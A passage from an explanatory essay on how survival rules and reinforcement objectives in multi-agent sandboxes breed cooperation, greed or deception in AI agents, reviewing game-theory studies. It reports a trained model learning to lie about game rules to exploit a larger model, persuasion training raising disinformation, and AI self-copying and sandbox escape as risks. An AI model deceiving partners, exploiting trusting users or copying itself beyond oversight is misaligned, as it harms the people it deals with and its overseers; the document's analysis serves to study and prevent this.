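In an older experiment, the agents did interact with one another, but there was no neutral control. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives double that amount. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds, alternating between giving and receiving, and no two met twice. The six richest survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that had read the survivors' strategies and written their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.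 The agents' instructions, unlike those of the arithmetic agents, said that the best-performing half would survive.

Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while the agents' final resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend, and several of its runs improved and then fell sharply. Generosity never rose much in two of the five Claude runs, which began with average donations of 44% and 47%, compared with 50% to 54% in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that generosity has to start above some threshold to grow, though five runs are too few to establish this. All three models are long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current ones would play.

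The result is still a useful example because it has two possible explanations. Generous agents may have survived more often, as they did in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. Or new agents may have tended to rewrite the advice they read, making it kinder with Claude and meaner with GPT-4o, and there is some evidence of this in the numbers too. The first explanation belongs to the selection term of the Price equation and the second to the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not separate the two.

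In a neutral control, researchers would have picked the six survivors at random and told the new agents the same story about them. If donations had still risen, the generosity would have come from the model's own habits, and a buyer who moved the strategies to another model might lose it.

The option to punish also affected the models differently. Donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. The Claude populations punished in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer, while the Gemini populations punished in 14% and ended up much poorer.

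### When a reputation is worth keeping

In the donor game, the recipient never gives anything back to the donor, so a selfish agent has reason to give only if others hear about it. Suppose the donor gives up c, the recipient gains b, and agents give to everyone except those they know have refused others. Let q be the probability that a donor knows its partner's reputation.

Over one turn in each role, an agent that gives pays c and receives b, for a total of b − c. An agent that never gives pays nothing, and receives b only when the donor doesn't know its record, which averages (1 − q)b. Giving scores higher if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

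q > c/b.

When gifts double in value, c/b is 1/2, so donors have to know their partner's reputation more than half the time. A larger benefit lowers this threshold. In a market where only one customer in ten looks up a seller's record, reputation makes fair dealing profitable only if its value to the customer is more than ten times its cost to the seller.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, donors could see the recipient's previous move from the second round on. That comfortably satisfies the condition, yet the GPT-4o populations still gave less and less. A population that already gives selectively can hold off free riders if the condition is met, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that such a population will form.

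Conditional giving can decay even after it is established. If everyone gives, agents that give without checking score the same as those that check, so unconditional givers can spread by drift. If they make up a share u of the population, only the remaining donors can catch free riders, and givers outscore free riders only when q(1 − u) > c/b. With q at 0.9 and gifts that double in value, free riders gain the advantage once unconditional givers exceed about 44%. Cooperation in a sandbox where every agent gives may therefore be close to collapse.

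More stable norms let an agent refuse a known free rider without harming its own reputation. To apply these norms, donors need to know both whether their partner refused someone and whom it refused. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the visible history from three steps to one, the rise in cooperation shrank for Claude and disappeared for Gemini.

### Copying individuals or copying groups

A developer can also copy whole teams. For example, there could be two teams of four, with each member playing the prisoner's dilemma once against each teammate. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

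| | Group 1: three cooperators, one defector | Group 2: one cooperator, three defectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points per cooperator | 6 | 0 |
| Points per defector | 15 | 7 |
| Group total | 33 | 21 |

Half of the eight agents are cooperators. If the program hands out copies in proportion to individual points, cooperators get 18 of every 54 copies, and their share falls to a third. If it discards the lower-scoring group and copies everyone in the other, their share rises to three quarters. The two cases differ only in whether the program selects individuals or groups.

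Selecting groups can also preserve defectors. The top scorer among all eight agents is the defector in Group 1, and the program copies it along with the teammates it exploits. Both groups are then identical, so group selection can't favor either one. If the program also lets successful individuals multiply inside their group, the share of cooperators there will fall. A buyer who picks one agent from a winning team may pick the defector. Scoring agents across many random teams, as Softmax's league does, would expose it, because in this game a defector lowers any team's score.

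Hendrycks raises a different objection, that competition between groups breeds kindness within the group and hostility towards outsiders. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and attack outsiders. AI agents would be more likely to count one another as group members than to count humans, and groups without humans would win unless humans improved a group's performance. How far this applies to a sandbox depends on its survival rule. Sabotaging another team helps as much as improving one's own if the program keeps the best of ten teams, but it gains nothing if the program keeps every team that reaches a fixed score, provided that the teams don't also compete for the same resources.

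### Evolution without a stated objective

Some sandboxes have no score. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute filled a grid world with up to about 60,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network without memory. The agents had to find water, energy and a building material called biomass. An agent that gathered enough could produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. In *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the study: "There's no learning signal, so the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

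There was still a survival rule, but it was spread across the physics of the world. Agents could attack, and an agent that died dropped everything it carried, so killing a neighbour could provide a meal. Predation evolved even though nobody rewarded it. Agents that could see their surroundings attacked fairly rarely and killed about 75% of the time. Blind agents sometimes reached high kill rates too, apparently when they had crowded together, so not every death is evidence of a hunting strategy. These networks are tiny, and their behaviour is not evidence about malice in a language model. Still, a reviewer who looked only for a reward function would have found none and missed the incentive to kill.

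The agents also changed what the rule favoured. In a world with a beach, the early ones wandered inland, failed to find their way back to the water and died, leaving their biomass there. After enough deaths, most of the free biomass lay on land, where almost no agent could use it. A trip inland and back, which had usually been fatal, was now the best way to get biomass. Populations without a compass mostly died out at this point. Those with one evolved regular foraging trips, and in worlds of at least 256 by 256 cells they did so in every run. In smaller worlds, the outcome depended more on luck. The physics never changed, but a judgement made at the start of a run about what the rule favours may still be wrong by the end.

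### The dispute over harmful evolution

Hendrycks expects selection to make AI systems selfish in general, not only in badly designed sandboxes. Selfishness here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between versions, and differences in how widely versions spread, and commercial AI development has all three. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents different limits. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally earn more, and competitors will copy it. Reciprocity protects humans only while they have something to offer in return.

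In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs because they decide which animals reproduce. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since people choose which ones to develop and release. Market competition doesn't have to undermine this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines whose planes crash.

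Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated doesn't mean safe, as fighting dogs show. They also concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its makers understand it poorly, and that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things.

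Boudry and Friederich are right on the general point. Selection favours whichever traits get agents copied more, and a breeder can make sure that selfish agents are copied less. Hendrycks is in effect claiming that commercial markets will copy them more, and neither side has measured this. But control over reproduction gives less protection than the comparison with dogs suggests. In the token market, people wrote the rule and a program under their control did all the copying, yet they still got agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. The program used only the agents' balances, and a breeder who looked at their answers would have stepped in. The airline comparison has a similar gap, because plane crashes are public but a customer cheated by an agent may never find out.

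*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the dangerous kind is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answered that breeding can go wrong too, because evaluators can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an agent does something disastrous in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 situations will miss it about 90% of the time, and selection can't remove the behaviour when the test misses it.

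They also cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, which would matter if systems could escape a sandbox. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to their colleagues at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing reviews.

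### A checklist for reading a survival rule

1. Find every point at which something removes or copies an agent. Include choices that people make by hand, such as releasing the best of ten training runs, and in a world without scores, include whatever lets an agent reproduce or kills it.
2. Write down what an agent earns, in copies, for each behaviour that matters. Do this for the bad ones too: a lie that works, a lie that fails, a worthless answer, a broken promise to a partner who can't retaliate. If a bad behaviour earns as much as the good alternative, the rule won't remove it.
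3. Check whether agents have to beat one another or only reach a fixed standard. If they have to beat one another, harming a rival can pay.
4. Before any selection, vary the prompts or weights and measure which traits move together. Expect unpriced traits to follow the priced ones.
5. Ask for a neutral control with the same copying method and about the same number of replacements per round, and for several runs of each condition. Compare final values with the control's as well as with the starting point.
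6. Estimate how often partners know an agent's record, and compare that with the cost of fair dealing divided by its benefit. Then do the same sum for the market where the agent will work.
7. Find out whether the program copied individuals or teams. If it copied teams, ask how this particular agent scored with other teammates.
8. Repeat the exercise with data from late in the run, when the other agents and the supply of resources may have changed what pays.
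9. Make sure that no agent can start a copy of itself or alter the record that decides who survives.

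## Choosing a training method that yields reciprocity instead of greed

A developer who trains one agent by reinforcement learning, instead of selecting from a population, has to decide what to reward. Rewarding the agent's own score is the obvious choice, but in social dilemmas it often works poorly even for a developer who cares only about that score, because the agents usually end up defecting against one another.

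### When cooperation pays

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, a point in the next round is worth γ points now, a point in the round after that γ² points, and so on. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, again with a partner that never forgives a defection. Defecting gains the agent 5 − 3 = 2 points at once. It also costs 3 − 1 = 2 points in every later round, which adds up to 2γ/(1 − γ) in today's points. Cooperating is at least as good when

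2γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For other payoffs, the threshold is the extra payoff an agent gets by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating, divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual defection. The threshold of one half above matches the continuation probability in the first section because discounting the future and a chance that the game ends both reduce the weight of later rounds in the same way. When both apply, the effective discount factor is the discount factor multiplied by the continuation probability. An agent with a discount factor of 0.96 whose customers return 30% of the time has an effective factor of about 0.29, which is too low to sustain cooperation at the payoffs above.

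Piche and colleagues trained language models on this game with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives future rewards enough weight to support cooperation. Agents trained on their own reward still defected. Training on games of random length instead of ten rounds made no difference, even though a known last round weakens the threat of retaliation.

### Why own-reward learners miss it

The threshold assumes a partner that retaliates, and early in training there may not be one. Suppose two copies of a model play each other, and each cooperates 70% of the time after the other has cooperated and 50% of the time after it has defected. Always cooperating then earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points a round on average, while always defecting earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so training makes both copies defect more often. Once both defect every time, a copy that tries cooperating gets 0 points that round instead of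 1.

Either copy could escape by becoming stricter and cooperating only with a partner that cooperates, because its partner would then learn that defecting brings less reward than cooperating. But the partner would learn this over later training updates, and a naive learner's update accounts for how the current partner reacts during a game while ignoring how the game will change that partner afterwards. The reward used in training therefore leaves out the main benefit of being strict.

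This doesn't make defection inevitable. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives when self-interested learners that remember one round will keep cooperating in a two-way donor game with cost c and benefit b. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the discount factor γ is greater than c/b. Win-stay, lose-shift, a more forgiving rule, cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after the others. It needs γ > c/(b − c), and simulated learners found it reliably, even though mutual defection was also stable.

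With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, win-stay, lose-shift can't sustain cooperation at any discount factor below 1. Its only punishment is one round of mutual defection, so a defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 discounted points in the next round. Small changes in a sandbox's payoffs can therefore determine which kinds of cooperation are available to its learners.

The choice of training partners matters too. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that small networks trained only on their own reward still learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against scripted players with randomly chosen habits, and had to work out from the moves which kind it faced. The learners fell back into mutual defection when they were told their partner's identity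 or when the scripted players were removed.

Training with varied partners taught the agents to adapt to a partner during a game, which left them open to extortion. A partner could reward an adaptive agent just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the points. When two agents tried this on each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. But when Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. A customer who adjusts to an agent's demands but can't make any in return is in much the same position as the frozen agent.

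### Three games and the same greedy ending

Small networks have learned to defect in such games since the 1990s. Language models start out fairly cooperative, so it wasn't obvious that they would do the same. Piche and colleagues tested open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three two-player games.

One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another, Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent, and the two agents' values differ for at least one kind of item. Both agents can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each kind they want to keep. If their claims exceed the supply, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims.

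The remaining game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. The agents divide ten coins, and each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither agent can tell who has the winning hand without learning the other's hand, so each sends one message before making its claim. The program then reveals both hands and claims, so if one agent lied, the other may punish it in the next round.

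All the model families ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the mutual-defection score and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models did better for a while and then collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started low and became greedy right away. Agents in Split No-Comm claimed every item, even those they hardly valued.

In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands and then each claimed all ten coins. An evaluator who only compared their statements with their hands would have correctly called them honest, but learned nothing about how they divide the coins. When both agents claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so over many rounds each averages 27.5 points. If the agent with the losing hand claimed nothing, each would average 50.

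### Rewarding the total instead

A simple remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both scores. Piche and colleagues compared this with own-reward training and the Advantage Alignment method, using Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the row agent's points listed first.

| Training objective | Among themselves | Against own-reward agents | Against summed-reward agents |
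| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward | 27.5 each | 27.5 each | 50.6 to 17.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 each | 17.5 to 50.6 | 49.9 each |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 each | 26.2 to 30.0 | 44.9 to 37.1 |

Training on summed reward produced nearly perfect cooperation among agents trained the same way, but these agents did worse against greedy partners than a perfect cooperator would. An agent that always claims all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one averages at least 25 against a partner that always claims everything. These agents averaged 17.5, so they must sometimes have claimed fewer than ten coins with a winning hand, even though the coins were then worth ten times as much to them.

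They also give a partner no reason to be fair, since it can expect 49.9 points if it cooperates and 50.6 if it grabs everything. Training never exposed this weakness because, as in Softmax's team games, partners who share a score have no motive to exploit each other. Small networks trained on a summed reward have the same weakness. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found that selfish agents exploited these networks in a negotiation game and that the networks never learned to retaliate.

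Summed reward may still be the better choice for a closed team of agents owned by one company, since it beats Advantage Alignment by 49.9 to 41.6 when everyone cooperates, but it becomes a liability once outsiders can join the game.

### How Advantage Alignment works

An action's advantage for a player is how much better that player does after the action than it would on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage for the agent is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner. At round t, the training signal is

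A¹(t) + βγ · A²(t) · S(t), where S(t) = the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹(k) over all earlier rounds k.

A¹ is the agent's own advantage, A² is the partner's, and β sets the strength of the extra term. S(t) summarises how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most.

Duque and colleagues derived this by assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more the action is worth to it. The agent can then influence the partner's choices by changing what they lead to. If the partner's recent moves have been good for the agent, the agent should let the partner do well next, so that those moves become worth repeating. If they have been bad for the agent, it should make sure the partner doesn't benefit from them.

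Consider an agent that grabs more than its share. Its own advantage is +1, its partner's is −2, and the weight βγ is 1.

| Past sum S | Calculation | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (dealings have gone well) | 1 + (−2)(+1) | −1 |
| 0 (no history) | 1 + (−2)(0) | +1 |
| −1 (dealings have gone badly) | 1 + (−2)(−1) | +3 |

Training makes the grab less likely after good dealings, but after bad ones it reinforces the grab three times as strongly as ordinary reinforcement learning would. For a generous act that lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, the training signal is +1 after good dealings and −3 after bad ones. Because the signal depends on the history, the agent learns to treat partners according to how they have treated it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learned behavior is close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

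The formula also shows some limits of reciprocity. The agent still pursues its own return, and it helps its partner to increase that return later. A one-round game has no earlier or later rounds, so the extra term vanishes and the training signal is the same as in own-reward training. The negotiating agent from the earlier example meets most of its customers only once, so those encounters would not push it towards fairness.

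S(t) also records how the agent has fared, but not who was responsible, so an agent with a run of bad luck could learn to be harsh with a partner who had done nothing wrong. Piche and colleagues reduce this problem by playing the same deal several times and comparing each result with the others, which removes the luck of the deal from the advantages. Developers can replay a deal this way in a simulator, but they can seldom do so in a market.

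The method's main attraction is that it gives an agent's partners a reason to cooperate. A greedy agent earns 30.0 points when paired with an Advantage Alignment agent, while Advantage Alignment agents earn 41.6 when paired with each other. When Piche and colleagues trained new agents to maximize their own reward against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate because it raised their own scores.

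### A small model that learned to mislead a larger one

A fixed partner without this kind of reciprocity fared much worse. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on its own reward, to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. They ran the larger model at low reasoning effort and didn't train it further. The Qwen agent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its partner, and the gap kept widening on average across the three runs.

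Some of the gain came from lying about the rules. When both hands were known and GPT-OSS-120B had rock against the trained agent's scissors, the trained agent would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example conversation, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and didn't consider whether its partner might be deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, produced the same behavior after about 150 steps.

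The same objective had produced truthful messages when both agents were learning. Lying gains an agent nothing if its partner will claim all the coins regardless of the message, but it gains a lot if the partner believes the lie. Truthfulness in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how an own-reward agent will talk to trusting people. Training a fresh opponent against a frozen agent is also useful for auditing, since it can reveal weaknesses that the agent's usual partners never test.

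### What the averages hide

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split turned greedy. A buyer gets one agent from one run, so the variation between runs matters more than the average score. If the two greedy runs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.3, and the published mean of 41.6 would be too high for the greedy runs and too low for the others.

The same correction changes the results against unconditional cooperators. On average the agents scored 44.9 points and these partners scored 37.1. If the two failed runs behaved like other greedy agents, the remaining six shared the points almost equally, at about 43 to 44. In Split No-Comm the average was 134 to 102.7, and a similar correction for two failed runs still leaves the agents ahead by roughly 131 to 114. So at least in that game, some agents that had learned reciprocity took advantage of partners who never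 retaliated. These partners most resemble trusting customers, so a buyer should ask for the results against them separately from the results against greedy agents.

In the failed runs, messages drifted away from the required format, a sign of a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used when writing and those the training code used. When Piche and colleagues applied the Qwen settings to Olmo3 7B Instruct, a model from another family, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so the method might work on it with more effort, but settings that work on one model may not work on another.

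The training method needs several parts to produce reciprocity. Setting β to zero made every run greedy, as did removing the store of past opponents in Split No-Comm. Without the comparison between repeated deals, agents in Trust-and-Split barely learned. Too large a β also causes problems. The extra term multiplies two values, so agents can raise it by making both negative, doing badly themselves while harming their partner.

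Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term in Advantage Alignment contributes nothing once both players are at an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Constant mutual defection is one such equilibrium. Advantage Alignment may keep a friendly model from becoming greedy, but the extra term does not help a pair that has already settled into mutual defection to leave it.

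All the language-model results come from two-player games, in which an agent always knows whom to punish. In a larger group, retaliation may hit bystanders. The only evidence here from a larger group comes from small neural networks. Duque and colleagues tested five copies of their agent with two exploiters in a game where seven players harvest apples, which stop regrowing if the players take too many. Their agents scored 1.63, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a trained exploiter, and no rival method exceeded 0.94. But Duque and colleagues had picked the best of ten training runs, and the score counts only the five copies' harvest.

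### Reciprocity without seeing the partner's reward

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards. A simulator can supply them, but a company that wants to train on live negotiations can't observe its customers' advantages. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates them by predicting how the partner will respond to each possible action, then using its own value function to judge how good the outcome would be from the partner's position.

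An agent with only a cooperative policy was easily exploited. In a prisoner's dilemma with a top payoff of 4, it averaged 0.7 points while a standard learner trained only on its own reward averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues then added a second, hostile policy. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator, and when the total passes a limit, it switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. Against this agent, the same kind of learner learned to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points.

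Punishment worked less well in a game that depends more on coordination. Two agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and each can disable the other for five rounds. The switching agent tried to do this about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents played each other. The pair's total score was 16, slightly below the 18 for the version that never punished, but results varied too much across the five runs to show which version did better.

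The method has a more basic limit for commercial use. An agent can judge outcomes from the other player's position only if both players have the same actions and face the same kind of game. Two traders may meet this condition, but a seller who assumes that a customer wants what the seller wants will often be wrong.

Training an agent to account for how its partner learns doesn't guarantee fairness. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) first had two copies of a small Gemma model learn the prisoner's dilemma without accounting for each other's learning, and both ended up with 1 point a round. They then replaced one copy with an agent that updated its weights only after its partner had gone through several rounds of learning, so that its reward also reflected how the partner changed. This agent steered its partner into positions it could exploit in competitive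 games, and towards cooperation in games where cooperating was best for both. A developer who uses this method therefore still has to choose payoffs that favour cooperation.

### Rewarding a win, or the skills behind it

Most social tasks have no payoff table, and developers may want to reward only the final result. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tried this on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where some players secretly belong to a hostile team and the rest try to find them through discussion and votes. A trained player received 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

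The agent learned little that lasted. In Werewolf, its average reward rose to about 0.88, then fell back to 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, but the agent still lost more games than it won. A win depends on many statements, votes and mistakes by other players, so a single reward at the end of the game gives very little information about which of them helped.

The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end by naming one particular opponent. Because so much depended on that guess, the final result was a usable training signal, and agents that always played this role improved steadily. They also learned to say almost nothing during the discussion except short agreements and to save their effort for the guess, which a developer hoping for a good teammate might not have expected.

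Rewards for particular skills worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for correctly identifying each player's team in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Other models improved too, but the DeepSeek-7B curve for that task is a placeholder for an unfinished run and shouldn't count as a replication. All five models also became more successful at getting a proposed team approved or rejected, by between 10.6% and 21.3%, when they were rewarded for changing other players' votes.

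They then combined rewards for reading and steering in full games, with the trained model controlling every player on one side. In nine-player Werewolf, its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The reward did not include winning, but it did include events such as voting out an enemy, which is most of what winning Werewolf takes. The trained team won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine wolf-side models.

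Evaluators read complete game records without knowing which model had played, and they rated the trained model higher than the untrained one. None of them had played against the agents they rated. The average rating for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 on a five-point scale, with 89 ratings for each version, but the small rise in human-like play could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people but also mention a "scalable evaluator" that overlapped with one of the opponent models, Qwen3.7-Plus, so it is unclear whether all the ratings came from humans.

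These agents' greater capability doesn't make them more cooperative. One of the steering tasks trained a player who knew who the werewolf was to direct suspicion at somebody else, and most models got better at it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward for persuasion can increase influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate, and that a reward for agreement may teach conformity. Trying to influence others can also backfire. When they prompted untrained models to plan how to sway others, without asking them to work out each player's role, Qwen3-4B's win rate in Werewolf fell from 21% to 12%. With both instructions, it rose to 34%.

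A developer can check for most of the following failures in training logs or with a few extra matches.

| What training rewards | Disposition to expect | Signs of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own score, against copies | Takes whatever the partner can't defend; may be truthful or deceptive, depending on which pays | Scores among copies settle at the mutual-defection level |
| Own score, against varied partners it has to identify | Cooperates with partners that can push back | Takes a growing share from a frozen partner that adapts to it |
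| Sum of both scores | Generous to everyone, without retaliation | Scores below the mutual-defection level against a greedy partner |
| Own score with Advantage Alignment | Repays good and bad treatment; no added push towards fairness in single encounters | Some runs end greedy; messages lose their format; unconditional cooperators get less than their share |
| Own score plus an estimate of the partner's, with spells of punishment | Cooperates, and attacks when disappointed | Attacks increase while the joint score doesn't |
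| Own score across a partner's learning | Steers partners towards whatever pays the agent | The partner's score falls as the agent's rises |
| Winning or losing | Hard to predict, unless one decision settles the game | Reward swings without a trend; the agent stops contributing |
| Reading and steering others | Perceptive and persuasive, for good or bad ends | Others follow the agent even when it is wrong or lying |

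## Recognising when competition for approval teaches deception

In many sandboxes, an agent wins by being chosen. For example, a simulated shopper picks one of two sales pitches, or a client awards a contract to one of two bidders, and the agent learns from the result. The chooser usually sees only what the agents write and can't check it. The small model in Trust-and-Split learned to make misleading claims because its partner accepted them, and a sandbox full of trusting customers gives agents the same opportunity in every round.

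### When lying pays

Let Δ be the increase in an agent's chance of being chosen when it adds a false claim. Let d be the chance that somebody detects the claim, and F the penalty for getting caught, measured in sales. Lying pays when

Δ > d × F.

Suppose an honest pitch wins 50% of the time and the same pitch with an invented feature wins 60%, so Δ is 0.10. If getting caught is as bad as losing two sales, the outcome depends on the detection rate.

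| Detection rate | Expected cost of the lie, in sales | Net gain per pitch, in sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | +0.10 |
| 2% | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.20 | −0.10 |

An agent that learned only from these payoffs would become honest in a sandbox that caught one lie in ten, but the same payoffs would favour lying in a market that caught one in fifty.

Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. If 10% of lies are detected, lying loses on average, but an agent that revises its strategy after a single lie will have gone unpunished 90% of the time. Even after 20 lies, there is a 12% chance that none has been caught.

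If the detection rate or the penalty is zero, an agent gains by lying whenever the audience prefers the false version, even slightly. A suspicious audience can still make the net gain from lying, Δ, negative by marking down claims that sound too good. So the first things to find out about such a sandbox are who does the choosing, what they can check, and what happens to an agent they catch lying.

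### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three competitions with no penalty for lying. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people commented on them and picked one. GPT-4o mini simulated all twenty from short biographies.

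El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member said about the two versions. Each method used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

GPT-4o measured misbehaviour by answering a fixed question about each test message. For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the source, so it would miss an invented endorsement without a number. For misrepresentation, it checked whether the message recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is only an indirect test of whether the message itself deceives. Human annotators nevertheless agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for each of these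 measures.

The published summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so "6.3%" means the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The increases in misbehaviour are relative to base rates, which were mostly small.

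The sales and election pairs also mix results from different training runs. The sales pair combines two training methods, and the election pair combines votes from Llama with disinformation from Qwen. The table below matches each increase with the win rate of the same trained model, and adds a case that went the other way.

| Task and trained model | Chosen over untrained model | Messages flagged, before and after | Relative change |
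| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% to 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media: Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media: Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −28.9% |

The sales increase is only about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. When El and Zou repeated the judging three times, the untrained model's rate ranged from 1.76% to 2.54% and the trained model's from 2.54% to 2.73%, so the increase could easily be noise in the judging. The increase for Qwen on social media is much clearer, because it is about 32 more posts and the ranges from the repeated judgements don't overlap.

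Llama's posts started with far more invented numbers than Qwen's, and training reduced them. With text feedback, both models ended at around 5%. This could be because the simulated audience liked a certain amount of statistical detail regardless of its source, but two models are too few to establish that.

The makeup of the audience also affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. In most cases, the trained models won by at least as much as before, and populist language and misrepresentation increased again. But on average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A developer who tests with one simulated audience therefore learns little about how training with another would change a model's behaviour.

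El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. The 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, so the persuasive skill carried over to human readers. GPT-4o had flagged lies in 2.6% of the trained model's test pitches. Even if such pitches won every comparison, they would add only about 1.3 percentage points to an even split, so most of the advantage must have come from honest pitches or from falsehoods that GPT-4o missed.

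Deception may have increased here partly as a correlated trait, like the loss of accuracy in the market that charged for words. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it promised soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. An audience that likes specific detail will reward both true and invented details, so a model that has run out of true ones can still win approval by inventing more.

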